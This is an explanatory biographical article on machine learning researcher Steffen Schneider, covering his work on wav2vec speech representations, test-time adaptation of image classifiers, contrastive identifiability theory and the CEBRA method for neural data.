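# Steffen Schneider: career and research from Tübingen and EPFL to Helmholtz Munich

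## Engineering studies and a year at Facebook AI, 2013 to 2019

Steffen Schneider is a German machine learning researcher who leads the Dynamical Inference Lab at Helmholtz Munich, a health research centre. His group develops AI methods for analysing biological processes that change over time, including in neuroscience. He took up the post in March 2024, two months after finishing a joint doctorate in Tübingen and Lausanne, he said in *Beyond the Thesis with Steffen Schneider* (2025), an interview with ELLIS, the European AI network that ran his doctoral programme. The Young Academy, a German body of 50 researchers from many disciplines, admitted him in June 2026, according to Helmholtz Munich's *Steffen Schneider Admitted to the Young Academy* (2026).

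### Studies and the master's thesis

According to the CV in his doctoral thesis, *Robust machine learning for neuroscientific inference* (2024), Schneider earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, information technology and computer engineering at RWTH Aachen University, where he studied from October 2013 to September 2016. He then moved to the Technical University of Munich and completed a master's in neuroengineering in December 2018.

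Much of his early research was on medical images. From May 2016 to February 2018 he was a research assistant in medical computer vision at Aachen. In the spring of 2017 he interned for three months at the University of Kent and Imperial College London, applying deep learning to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. From June 2017 to April 2018 he analysed molecular imaging data in Munich at the university hospital Klinikum rechts der Isar and at the Helmholtz centre, where he returned in 2024. In 2017 he co-authored a publication on NeuBtracker, a system for imaging neural activity and behaviour in freely moving fish, and was joint first author of another on a method for normalising the colours of stained tissue slides.

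The tissue slides illustrate a problem that recurs in his later work. Two laboratories can dye the same tissue in slightly different shades, and a network trained on one laboratory's slides may fail on the other's. Such a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift, and domain adaptation is the study of how to adjust a model to it. Schneider first worked on domain adaptation in his master's thesis, which he wrote between April and September 2018 in the group of Matthias Bethge, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Tübingen.

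Two workshop papers with Alexander Ecker, Jakob Macke and Bethge date from the same year. Schneider, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Salad*, released an open-source toolbox that put existing adaptation methods into one framework. In *Multi-Task Generalization and Adaptation between Noisy Digit Datasets* (2018), the same four researchers tested how little of a network one has to change when the data change. Their network read digits, for instance from photographs of house numbers. Between its layers sat normalisation steps, each of which subtracts a mean from the signal, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a scale and adds an offset. The researchers trained the whole network on one dataset and then refitted only these four kinds of numbers for each new one. That came to about 8,000 parameters beside roughly a million others. (They put the share at 0.1%, though their own rounded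 figures make it just under 1%.)

With the 8,000 numbers fitted to almost clean house-number images, accuracy fell from 96% on those images to 47% under the strongest Gaussian noise, which randomly alters every pixel. Refitting them for that noise raised accuracy to 77% and lowered it by only three points on the almost clean images. Noise that turns single pixels black or white was harder to correct, with accuracy under the strongest version rising from 31% to 62%. These are best-case figures because the refitting used correct labels for the noisy images, and such labels are usually missing in practice. Adapting the same normalisation steps without labels became the first topic of Schneider's doctorate.

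### wav2vec

Before his doctorate, Schneider was an AI resident at Facebook AI Research in Menlo Park, California, from October 2018 to September 2019. He worked on speech recognition with Michael Auli, Alexei Baevski and Ronan Collobert. In his thesis acknowledgements, he credits Auli with a "profound influence" on his approach to rigorous research and Baevski with teaching him to run experiments at scale. Collobert advised him on speech recognition, the first task with sequential data that he had worked on.

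Speech recognisers of the time learned from recordings that people had transcribed. Deep Speech 2, a leading system, used 12,000 hours of these recordings, and few languages have a comparable amount. In *Wav2vec*, their plain-language account of the project, Baevski, Shah and colleagues (2019) noted that less than half of the people on Facebook spoke English, while training sets for other languages were often small or did not exist. The residency project was an attempt to learn from untranscribed audio, which is far easier to collect.

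A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, which researchers call a representation or an embedding. Two people who say the word "cat" produce quite different sound waves, but a good speech representation assigns similar numbers to both. Self-supervised learning trains a network without human labels, on a task made from the data. For example, the network can learn to fill in a word hidden from a sentence, since the original sentence supplies the answer. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to related samples, such as two crops of the same photograph, and dissimilar ones to unrelated samples. Researchers can use labels to determine which samples are related, but they can also use the way the data arise, which requires no labeling.

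In *wav2vec* (Schneider, Baevski and colleagues, 2019), the related samples are a stretch of speech and the sound that actually follows it. The model takes in the raw waveform, at 16,000 measurements per second. An encoder network slides five layers of small filters along the waveform and produces a vector $z_i$ every 10 milliseconds, each summarising about 30 milliseconds of sound. A nine-layer context network then combines the most recent of these vectors into a vector $c_i$ that covers about 210 milliseconds. Its filters reach only backwards in time, so $c_i$ includes no later sound.

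The training task is to recognise what comes next. For every position $i$ and every distance $k$ from 1 to 12 steps (10 to 120 milliseconds ahead), the model compares the true future vector $z_{i+k}$ with ten distractors, vectors $\tilde z$ drawn at random from the same recording. In the example that Baevski, Shah and colleagues chose, the model hears the "c" of "cat" and has to pick out the "a" and the "t" that follow. The loss for distance $k$, which training makes as small as possible, is

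$$L_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{T-k} \Big( \log \sigma\big(z_{i+k}^\top h_k(c_i)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde z \sim p_n}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\tilde z^\top h_k(c_i)\big)\big] \Big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the recording in steps, and $h_k(c_i) = W_k c_i + b_k$ is a linear prediction from the context, with separate weights for each distance. The product $z^\top h_k(c_i)$ is large when a candidate fits the prediction, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns that score into a probability that the candidate is the true one. The first term therefore rewards a high probability for the real future, and the second rewards a low probability for distractors, which are drawn from the distribution $p_n$. Since $\lambda$ equals the number of distractors, the second term is in practice a sum over all ten. The total loss is the sum of the losses for the twelve distances.

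This is easier than predicting the waveform, which would require modelling every detail of the sound. The network only has to estimate how much more likely a given sound is after this context than in general. Distractors from the same recording worked better than distractors from other speakers, presumably because the network could rule out the latter by voice alone. Aäron van den Oord and colleagues had used a similar loss in 2018 and evaluated it by classifying phonemes, the single sounds of a language. The Facebook team went further and used the network's output in a complete speech recogniser.

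A conventional recogniser receives log-mel filterbank features, which are calculated by a fixed procedure and measure the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. Schneider and his colleagues replaced these features with the context vectors $c_i$. They kept the rest of the recogniser, which consists of an acoustic model that outputs letter probabilities and a decoder that uses a dictionary and a language model to turn the letters into likely words.

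### The Wall Street Journal test

The main test used recordings of people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles, with about 81 hours of transcribed speech for training. The measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. With filterbank features, the recogniser had a word error rate of 3.46%. Representations from the larger version of wav2vec, which had been trained on 960 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, reduced this by 30%, to 2.43%.

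The often-quoted 36% reduction in errors comes from a different experiment, in which Schneider and colleagues kept only about eight hours of transcripts and used a simpler language model. The error rate there fell from about 15.2% to 9.7%. The method helped most when transcripts were scarce, but a recogniser trained with eight hours of them still made far more errors than one trained with 81. More unlabelled audio also helped. With the simpler language model, pre-training on 80 hours of audiobooks lowered the test error rate only from 5.64% to 5.55%, while 960 hours lowered it to 4.57%. Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged in its announcement that such methods still need extremely large amounts of unlabelled data.

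Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 3.1% on the same test, but it used 12,000 hours of labelled data, about 150 times the 81 hours used in *wav2vec* (2019). The revised preprint of September 2019 correctly gives the saving as "two orders of magnitude". The version in the Interspeech conference proceedings gives it as "three orders of magnitude", a factor of a thousand, although its results table lists the same 12,000 and 81 hours. Meta's publication page for the paper repeats the error.

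Even the factor of 150 somewhat overstates wav2vec's contribution. The baseline recogniser used the same 81 hours without pre-training, and at 3.46% it was already close to Deep Speech 2. The baseline therefore already achieved most of the saving in transcripts, probably because the training recordings closely resembled the test recordings. The drop from 3.46% to 2.43% is the better measure of what the new representations contributed.

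### Turning sound into units

The second paper of the residency, *vq-wav2vec* (Baevski, Schneider and Auli, 2019), built a finite vocabulary for speech by adding a step between the encoder and the context network. Language models such as BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, work on items from such a vocabulary, but sound doesn't have one. Baevski and Schneider shared first authorship.

The added step, quantisation, replaces each encoder vector with entries from a learned list, the codebook. It splits the vector into two halves and picks one of 320 codebook entries for each, which allows 320 × 320, or about 102,000, combinations. Each combination serves as a word. The context network now works with the codebook entries, but the rest of the training is the same as in wav2vec, and the contrastive loss determines which entries are useful.

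Choosing an entry from a list causes a technical difficulty. Networks learn by small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss, and a hard choice has no such direction, since a tiny change in the input usually leaves the choice as it was. The authors tried two known remedies:

- With the Gumbel-softmax, the network gives each entry $j$ a score $l_j$, adds random noise $v_j$ and picks the highest total. For the learning step it uses the smooth probabilities $p_j = e^{(l_j+v_j)/\tau} / \sum_k e^{(l_k+v_k)/\tau}$ in place of the hard choice. The temperature $\tau$ falls during training from 2 to 0.5, so that the network tries out many entries before it commits itself.
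- With k-means, the network picks the codebook entry nearest to the encoder vector and passes the learning signal straight through to the encoder, as if no replacement had taken place. Two extra terms in the loss keep the entries and the encoder vectors close together.

Once BERT training followed, the two gave nearly the same accuracy.

The authors then converted the 960 hours of audiobooks into 345 million units and trained BERT on them. They hid runs of ten units, about a tenth of a second, because a single 10-millisecond unit would have been too easy to guess from its neighbours. They then fed BERT's representations into the same kind of recogniser as before. The table gives word error rates on the *Wall Street Journal* test for the Gumbel-softmax version.

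| Input to the recogniser | No language model | Simple language model | Character-based language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filterbank features | 13.93% | 5.64% | 3.46% |
| wav2vec (large) | 11.20% | 4.32% | 2.43% |
| vq-wav2vec units alone | 14.67% | 6.10% | not reported |
| vq-wav2vec units with BERT | 9.39% | 3.62% | 2.34% |

The units on their own did worse than the old filterbank features. Only about 13,500 of the possible combinations were used after training, and that small vocabulary loses too much of the sound. The units are useful because they make it possible to apply BERT, which produces the improvement. This improvement is clearest without a language model. With the best language model, the gain over wav2vec is only 0.09 percentage points, which is weak evidence. Phoneme recognition on TIMIT, a small standard dataset, gives firmer support, with the error rate falling from 14.7%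 to 11.6%.

Baevski, Schneider and Auli also fed the units directly into a standard text-processing model, without BERT, to produce transcripts. The error rate on clean audiobook speech was 6.2%, compared with 2.5% for the best published system. Although the recogniser was not competitive, the experiment showed that software made for text could run on sound with little change.

### What followed in speech recognition

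Schneider did not co-author wav2vec 2.0, the better-known system of this family. He had left Facebook in September 2019 and begun his doctorate that November. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) kept the contrastive task and a codebook of the same size, two groups of 320 entries, but merged two previously separate stages. Their model hides about half of the encoder's output, and a transformer, the type of network behind BERT, is trained to identify the correct unit for each gap among 100 distractors while the units are still being learned.

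Merging the two steps reduced errors. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 9.1% on clean audiobook speech, compared with 16.3% for an earlier system that learned its units in a separate step. Both used ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 short recordings), the same unlabelled audio and the same type of language model. A larger version of wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues pre-trained on 53,000 hours of audio, reached 4.8%.

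Speech models have since moved well beyond these figures. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) extended open-source recognition to more than 1,600 languages. In *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) relayed that StepAudio 3 ASR, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in September 2026 with a word error rate of 1.7%. That index is a different test from the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, so its 1.7% is not directly comparable with the 2.43% of 2019.

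## Doctoral research on robust vision, 2019 to 2023

In November 2019 Schneider began a doctorate under Matthias Bethge, who advised him on machine learning, and Mackenzie Mathis, who advised him on neuroscience. He had written his master's thesis in Bethge's Tübingen group. Mathis was then at Harvard University's Rowland Institute, and Schneider became her first doctoral student. In his doctoral thesis, he recalls that Bethge introduced him to Mathis after hearing of his interest in how the brain controls movement. Schneider spent February and March 2020 at the Rowland Institute, and Mathis moved her laboratory to EPFL in Switzerland the same year.

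Schneider was in the first intake of the ELLIS PhD programme, in which each student has supervisors in two countries, and this made the arrangement possible. He told ELLIS that he split his time about equally between Tübingen and EPFL, and that the two research communities differ even in how they write papers and conceive projects.

Schneider's doctoral project was titled "Robustness and Adaptation in Brains and Machines", according to the ELLIS page *Steffen Schneider*. Mathis's group studied how animals correct their movements, for example when a force pushes a limb off course, and Bethge's group studied how image classifiers cope with distribution shift. Schneider planned to compare the representations in adapting networks with those in the brain. His robustness papers deal only with machines, while the work on neural data led to CEBRA, a method for analysing recordings of brain activity.

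Schneider planned to finish his doctorate in October 2022 but presented the thesis in January 2024. He did two internships during the doctorate. From September 2020 to January 2021 he worked remotely for Amazon Web Services in Tübingen on adaptation and networks that learn to separate a scene into objects. From May to July 2022 he was at Meta in New York, where Laurens van der Maaten and Ishan Misra introduced him to models that combine images and text.

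### Batch norm adaptation

Image classifiers that do well on clean photographs often fail on blurred, noisy or foggy ones. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of objects. Researchers normally had a network classify each image in isolation. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argued that this practice underrates networks in many applications. A car in a sandstorm or a hospital with a new scanner receives many images with the same defect, and the network could use them to adjust itself even without labels, which is called test-time adaptation. Schneider shared first authorship with Evgenia Rusak of the University of Tübingen, and the senior authors included Wieland Brendel, who mentored him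 in the first half of the doctorate.

Their method changes only the normalisation steps, which Schneider had already refitted using labels in his 2018 digit experiments. A vision network has many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so that later layers receive signals centred on zero with a spread of one. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored averages from the whole training set.

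The stored numbers fit clean photographs. Fog or noise changes the typical strength and spread of many channels, and subtracting the old mean then no longer centres the signal. Later layers receive values on a scale that they did not meet in training. Schneider and Rusak therefore mixed the stored statistics with those of the new images:

$$\bar\mu = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{N}{N+n}$$

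The subscript $s$ stands for the source (the training data) and $t$ for the target (the $n$ new images). The weight of the stored statistics is $w$, and $N$ sets how many images they count for.

For example, a channel might have a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, while eight foggy images have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. With $N = 16$, the stored values get a weight of 16/24 and the new ones 8/24. The mixed mean is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 5 = 3, and the mixed variance is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3. A signal of 5 is average for these images, so it should be normalized to 0. The stored statistics give (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, which later layers treat as a strong response. The mixed statistics give (5 − 3)/√3, or about 1.15. With 48 foggy images, the result would be about 0.57.

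Setting $N = 0$ removes the error in this example, but a mean and variance estimated from very few images are unreliable. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, $N = 0$ beat no adaptation only with about eight or more images, while $N = 16$ helped even with one.

The standard measure on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, which divides a network's error by that of the 2012 network AlexNet and averages over the corruptions. A score of 100% is therefore as bad as AlexNet. Adaptation lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. These results used all 50,000 images with the same corruption for adaptation, but 16 to 32 images were enough for most of the gain. All 25 classifiers in a standard software library improved, typically by about ten points.

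The technique was already known in domain adaptation, and another group published similar results at about the same time. Schneider and Rusak added a broad test on corrupted images and argued for changing the benchmark. The result also helps explain why networks fail. The method doesn't change any trained weights, so the visual patterns that the network relies on must still be present in the corrupted images, largely on the wrong scale.

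Schneider and colleagues also looked for cases where adaptation does not help. When they shuffled the corruptions so that each batch contained a mixture, adaptation reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It did not help on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs with no systematic shift to correct. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, the error stayed above 99%. Perhaps most important for later work, adaptation did almost nothing for a ResNeXt-101 network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7% error before, 51.6% after), and it made a larger version worse.

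### Pretraining and the horse study

Large-scale pretraining thus seemed to bring some of the same benefits as adaptation. *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (Mathis, Biasi et al., 2019) examined pretraining for a different task, locating an animal's body parts in video. Schneider was the third author, after joint first authors Alexander Mathis and Thomas Biasi. An expert had marked 22 body parts in 8,114 frames showing 30 Thoroughbred horses. The researchers trained networks on 10 of the horses and tested them on new frames of those 10 and on the other 20.

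With enough training frames, networks trained from scratch did as well on familiar horses as networks pretrained on ImageNet. On unfamiliar horses, pretraining gave roughly a twofold advantage. Pretrained networks that classified ImageNet images more accurately also did better on unfamiliar horses. The weakest located 63.5% of body parts correctly on unfamiliar horses and the strongest 88.4%, compared with 95.2% and 99.9% on familiar ones. A location counted as correct if its error was within 30% of the distance from nose to eye. Pretraining also helped on artificially corrupted frames.

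Even the strongest network lost more than eleven points when only the horse and its surroundings changed. Schneider reports in his thesis that batch norm adaptation closed little of this gap.

### Self-learning

Schneider began the next project during the Amazon internship. It went further by retraining part of the network in use. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested methods in which a classifier learns from its own predictions on unlabelled images. Rusak and Schneider again shared first authorship.

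In pseudo-labelling, one copy of the network (the teacher) guesses the class of each image, and another copy (the student) trains on the guess as if it were a correct label. Entropy minimisation needs no separate teacher. It makes the quantity

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

as small as possible, where $p_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$. With two classes, a prediction of 70% to 30% has an entropy of 0.61 and one of 90% to 10% an entropy of 0.33, so training pushes the network towards confident answers. Both methods work when most guesses are right. A wrong guess, however, makes the network more confident in its mistake.

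To limit this damage, Rusak and Schneider used a method they called robust pseudo-labelling, whose loss gives doubtful guesses less influence. If the student assigns probability $p$ to the guessed class, the usual loss is $-\log p$ and theirs is $(1-p^q)/q$. This multiplies each image's influence on the weights by $p^q$. With $q = 0.8$, a guess at 90% probability keeps 92% of its influence, and a guess at 20% keeps 28%. In ResNet-50, they adjusted only the scales and offsets of the normalisation steps, about 5,300 numbers, which worked better than adjusting all 22.6 million.

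The table gives mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C from the two papers. Lower is better.

| Network | No adaptation | Batch norm adaptation | Robust pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained on heavily altered images | 53.6% | 45.4% | 41.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6% | 56.7% | 43.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on 3.5 billion images | 51.7% | 51.6% | 40.9% |
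| EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images | 28.3% | not reported | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 55.0% | not applicable | 54.4% |

Self-learning improved the Instagram-trained network by almost 11 points, where batch norm adaptation had failed. A related method that adjusted all the weights lowered a vision transformer's error from 62.3% to 43.5%. The exception, in the last row, was a network with group normalisation, which calculates its statistics separately for each image. Pseudo-labelling improved it by less than a point, and entropy minimisation raised its error to 56.4%. The abstract's claim of consistent improvements "irrespective of the model architecture" is therefore too strong.

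Harder shifts caused larger failures. Rusak and colleagues assembled a benchmark called ImageNet-D from pictures in six styles. EfficientNet-L2, their best network, improved on clip art (from 45.0% error to 37.9%) and on sketches (from 56.4% to 51.5%). Its error rose from 77.9% to 94.3% on infographics and from 98.4% to 99.4% on quick line drawings. The researchers suspected that a network that starts with so many wrong guesses has little to learn from. That is plausible for the line drawings, but it can't fully explain the infographics, where two ResNet-50 networks started with even higher errors and improved by four to five points.

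Self-learning also made the networks' confidence less reliable. ResNet-50's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, grew from 2.3% to 10.6%. Both methods also broke down if training went on too long. The researchers chose the stopping point using four separate corruptions and called the instability an important limitation, though one of their section headings reads "Self-learning universally improves models".

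### RDumb

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested this optimism. Ori Press of the University of Tübingen led the work and devised the resetting method the paper is named after. Schneider, Bethge and Matthias Kümmerer conceived the benchmark.

Earlier tests had mostly adapted a network to one corruption, then reset it before the next. In real use, fog turns to rain and daylight fades, and nobody resets the network. The new benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions, imitates this with runs of 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions, and one gradually fades while the other grows stronger. To keep the difficulty constant within a run, the researchers measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on each combination, using 463 million test images. They then built sequences that keep its accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each level has three speeds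 of change and three orders of corruptions, which makes 27 runs in total.

They considered a method to have collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same network without adaptation. The table shows average accuracy for ResNet-50 (higher is better).

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch norm adaptation | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
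| Tent (entropy minimisation) | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| CoTTA (restores 0.1% of the weights at every step) | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive images) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for leaving the original weights) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The group's own pseudo-labelling was among the methods that collapsed, though Rusak and Schneider had designed it for a fixed shift and had warned about long runs. Batch norm adaptation, an older and simpler method, outperformed the unadapted network at every level. It recalculates its statistics for each batch, so errors cannot build up.

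Errors build up in methods that train on their own predictions. A wrong prediction changes the weights, which leads to more wrong predictions and further changes in the same direction. Press and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model with one normalisation step and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, the model either levelled off at high accuracy or improved briefly and then collapsed. Its weights kept growing throughout, as they did in a real network. The steep growth came only after accuracy had already fallen, so it can't be used as a warning of collapse.

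RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On a new corruption, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches, then declined more slowly than it had risen. In a separate test, the reset interval made little difference, with accuracy at 46.0% for resets every 500 batches, 46.7% for 1,000 and 46.4% for 2,000.

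RDumb beat every method in the comparison with ResNet-50, but results with other networks were more mixed. EATA, its closest rival, collapsed on a vision transformer at the medium level, with 38.5% accuracy against 42.0% for the unadapted network, while RDumb reached 50.2%. At the hard level, EATA was ahead on four of nine networks, in some cases only slightly. On one of these, a Swin transformer, RDumb reached 8.0%, below the unadapted network's 9.3%, so even resetting did not always prevent collapse as the paper defines it. Press and colleagues still showed that several years of more elaborate methods had improved little on a very simple one.

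### Test-time adaptation in 2026

The networks in these experiments are now old, and the error rates matter mainly for comparing methods. Long runs remain a problem. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) examined a popular safeguard in which the teacher is a slowly moving average of past students. At each step, the teacher typically keeps 99.9% of its weights and takes 0.1% from the student. The original network's share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000, so the teacher eventually takes on the student's errors.

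On Press and colleagues' benchmark, one such method ended at 1.6% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for the unadapted network. When Sójka and colleagues froze the teacher at its original weights, the same method reached 27.2%. On the ordinary, shorter ImageNet-C sequence, the method had scored almost the same with a moving teacher (27.3%) as with a frozen one (28.8%), which supports the argument for longer tests.

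Refined forms of resetting also remain in use. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, objected that RDumb resets on a fixed schedule, whether or not the network needs it, and discards everything the network has learned. Their method measures how strongly predictions concentrate on a few classes, a typical sign of collapse. It resets only when this concentration exceeds its running average, starting with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin. They reported a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard level of the benchmark, though accuracy there is so low that the network probably still misclassifies most images.

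Batch norm adaptation is still surprisingly effective. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* that it raised accuracy on a set of small corrupted images from 57.5% to 78.0%. Averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image added less than two points. But the method still depends on the mix of classes in each batch. If a batch contains mostly one class, its mean includes the features that distinguish that class, and the normalisation subtracts them. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches sorted by class, batch norm adaptation combined with mirror images reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues then used a small number of labels to decide whether to adapt on each batch, which brought accuracy back to 51.3%, only 0.4 points above the unadapted network.

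## Identifiability theory, CEBRA and the finished thesis, 2021 to 2025

The robustness papers measured networks by their error rates. A neuroscientist who trains a network on brain recordings often wants to study the representation itself, which takes more than a low error rate. Suppose two networks each turn a rat's brain activity into points on a plane. One spaces the rat's positions along a track evenly, while the other squeezes half of the track into a corner. A flexible decoder can read the position equally well from both. Someone who saw only the second plane might conclude that the brain hardly distinguishes the places in that half, even though the squeezing came from the random numbers used to start training.

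Identifiability rules out such accidents by guaranteeing that, under stated assumptions, a method recovers the true latent variables (the unobserved quantities that produced the data) up to a known simple transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, give different numbers, but each is a linear rescaling of the other, so temperature differences that are equal on one scale are equal on the other. A thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still rank days from cold to warm, but equal differences between its readings don't correspond to equal differences in temperature.

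### The 2021 theorem

Schneider's first work on the subject was with Roland Zimmermann and Yash Sharma of the University of Tübingen, who shared first authorship with him. Wieland Brendel started the project and derived the theory with Zimmermann and Schneider, while Zimmermann and Sharma ran the experiments. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, asked why contrastive learning, the approach behind wav2vec, gives representations that are useful for so many tasks. They studied a common loss called InfoNCE:

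$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

The encoder $f$ turns an observation $x$ into a representation of fixed length. The positive sample $\tilde x$ is an observation related to $x$, and the $M$ negative samples $x_i^-$ are random observations. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If $\tau = 0.5$ and the similarity is 0.9 to the positive sample and 0.1 and −0.5 to two negative samples, the loss is 0.23. If the similarity to the positive sample drops to 0.1, the loss rises to 0.83.

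The theorem assumes that an unknown process $g$ turns latent variables $z$ into observations, $x = g(z)$, and that different latent variables never give the same observation. For a photograph, $z$ might contain the position and colour of an object, and $g$ would be the process that produces the image from them. The latent variables must be spread evenly over a sphere. The partner $\tilde z$ in a positive pair must be drawn with a probability proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$, so it tends to lie near $z$, and a larger $\kappa$ means closer pairs. If the encoder is flexible enough and reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited negative samples, it recovers $z$ without access to $g$, up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale.

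The proof follows the whole path from latent variables to representation, $h(z) = f(g(z))$. With unlimited negative samples, the loss equals a constant plus the cross-entropy between two distributions. One is the true distribution of partners, proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$. The other is the distribution that the encoder implies, proportional to $e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, which requires

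$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z$$

for every pair. On a sphere, the product of two points determines the angle between them, so $h$ preserves all angles. Only rotations and reflections do that.

A rotation still mixes the variables, so one number in the representation may combine position and colour. Zimmermann and colleagues proved a second result for latent variables in a box, using a loss based on distances instead of dot products. For suitable distances, which exclude ordinary Euclidean distance, the encoder recovers each variable separately, up to order, sign and scale.

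### Tests with broken assumptions

In the first experiments, a network with random weights scrambled ten latent variables, and an encoder had to recover them without labels. The measure was $R^2$, the share of variance in the true variables that a linear function of the representation explains. With all assumptions met, $R^2$ was 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for an encoder trained on the true values and 67% for the scrambled data. Drawing pairs from a distribution other than the assumed one did not lower the score, and unevenly spread latent variables lowered it only to between 98% and 99%. Recovery failed once the latent variables were more tightly concentrated than the positive pairs, because random samples were then as similar as related ones.

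The researchers also built 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 computer-generated images of an object under a spotlight. Ten variables determine each image: the object's position and rotation, the colours of the object and ground, and the spotlight's position and colour. The table shows results on separate test images. The last column measures how well individual numbers in the representation match individual variables.

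| Training | Linear recovery ($R^2$) | Match of single variables |
|---|---|---|
| With the true values as labels | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Contrastive, matching assumptions | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Contrastive, wrong distribution of pairs | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Contrastive, no box around the representation | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Contrastive, representation on a sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Sphere, with pairs made by altering an image | 45.5% | 46.3% |

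The last row, with pairs such as two crops of one image, is closest to ordinary practice and has the worst linear recovery. So the abstract's claim that the findings hold even when the assumptions are "severely violated" is true only for some violations. The theorem is more convincing as a guide to designing a loss than as an explanation of why standard contrastive learning works.

A test on driving videos also supports this. Zimmermann and colleagues used outlines of pedestrians from frames 0.05 seconds apart as positive pairs. In that time, most variables hardly change and a few change a lot. A loss designed for this pattern gave a 77% match for single variables, compared with 58% for a loss designed for changes that follow a bell curve.

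### How CEBRA works

Brain recordings offer natural pairs, because each moment has neighbours in time and often a record of what the animal was doing. Mackenzie Mathis needed a method that could use them. In her preface to Schneider's thesis, she explains that an animal still learning a task gives few or no repeated trials, which limits the usual analyses. Schneider developed CEBRA ("consistent embeddings of high-dimensional recordings using auxiliary variables") with her and Jin Hwa Lee, a master's student who shared first authorship with him. They released it as a preprint in 2022 and published it in *Nature* as Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*.

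In the rat experiment, the researchers first counted each neuron's electrical pulses in windows of 25 milliseconds. A recording of 100 neurons thus becomes a list of 100 counts for every window. The encoder, a network with five layers of filters along the time axis, takes in ten successive windows and returns a point on a sphere, with three or more coordinates. Training uses a version of InfoNCE that leaves the positive sample out of the sum in the denominator. Negative samples are random moments from the recording. The user decides how to choose the positive ones:

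- CEBRA-Time takes a moment shortly before or after the reference. It needs no information about behaviour.
- CEBRA-Behaviour takes a moment with related behaviour. For a category, such as a type of trial, it picks any moment with the same value. For a continuous quantity, it draws a change that really occurred over a short interval and looks for the moment that best fits the changed value. If the rat is at 60 cm and the drawn change is +8 cm, the positive sample is a moment when the rat was near 68 cm, possibly on a different run.
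- A hybrid version reserves some coordinates for behaviour and time together, and the rest for time alone.

Researchers can use the same rules to combine data from different animals. Each animal gets its own encoder, since the number of recorded neurons differs, but a positive pair can match moments when two animals were doing the same thing, so the encoders learn a shared space. Users can also remove an unwanted factor, such as the recording day, by sampling evenly across it for both positive and negative pairs.

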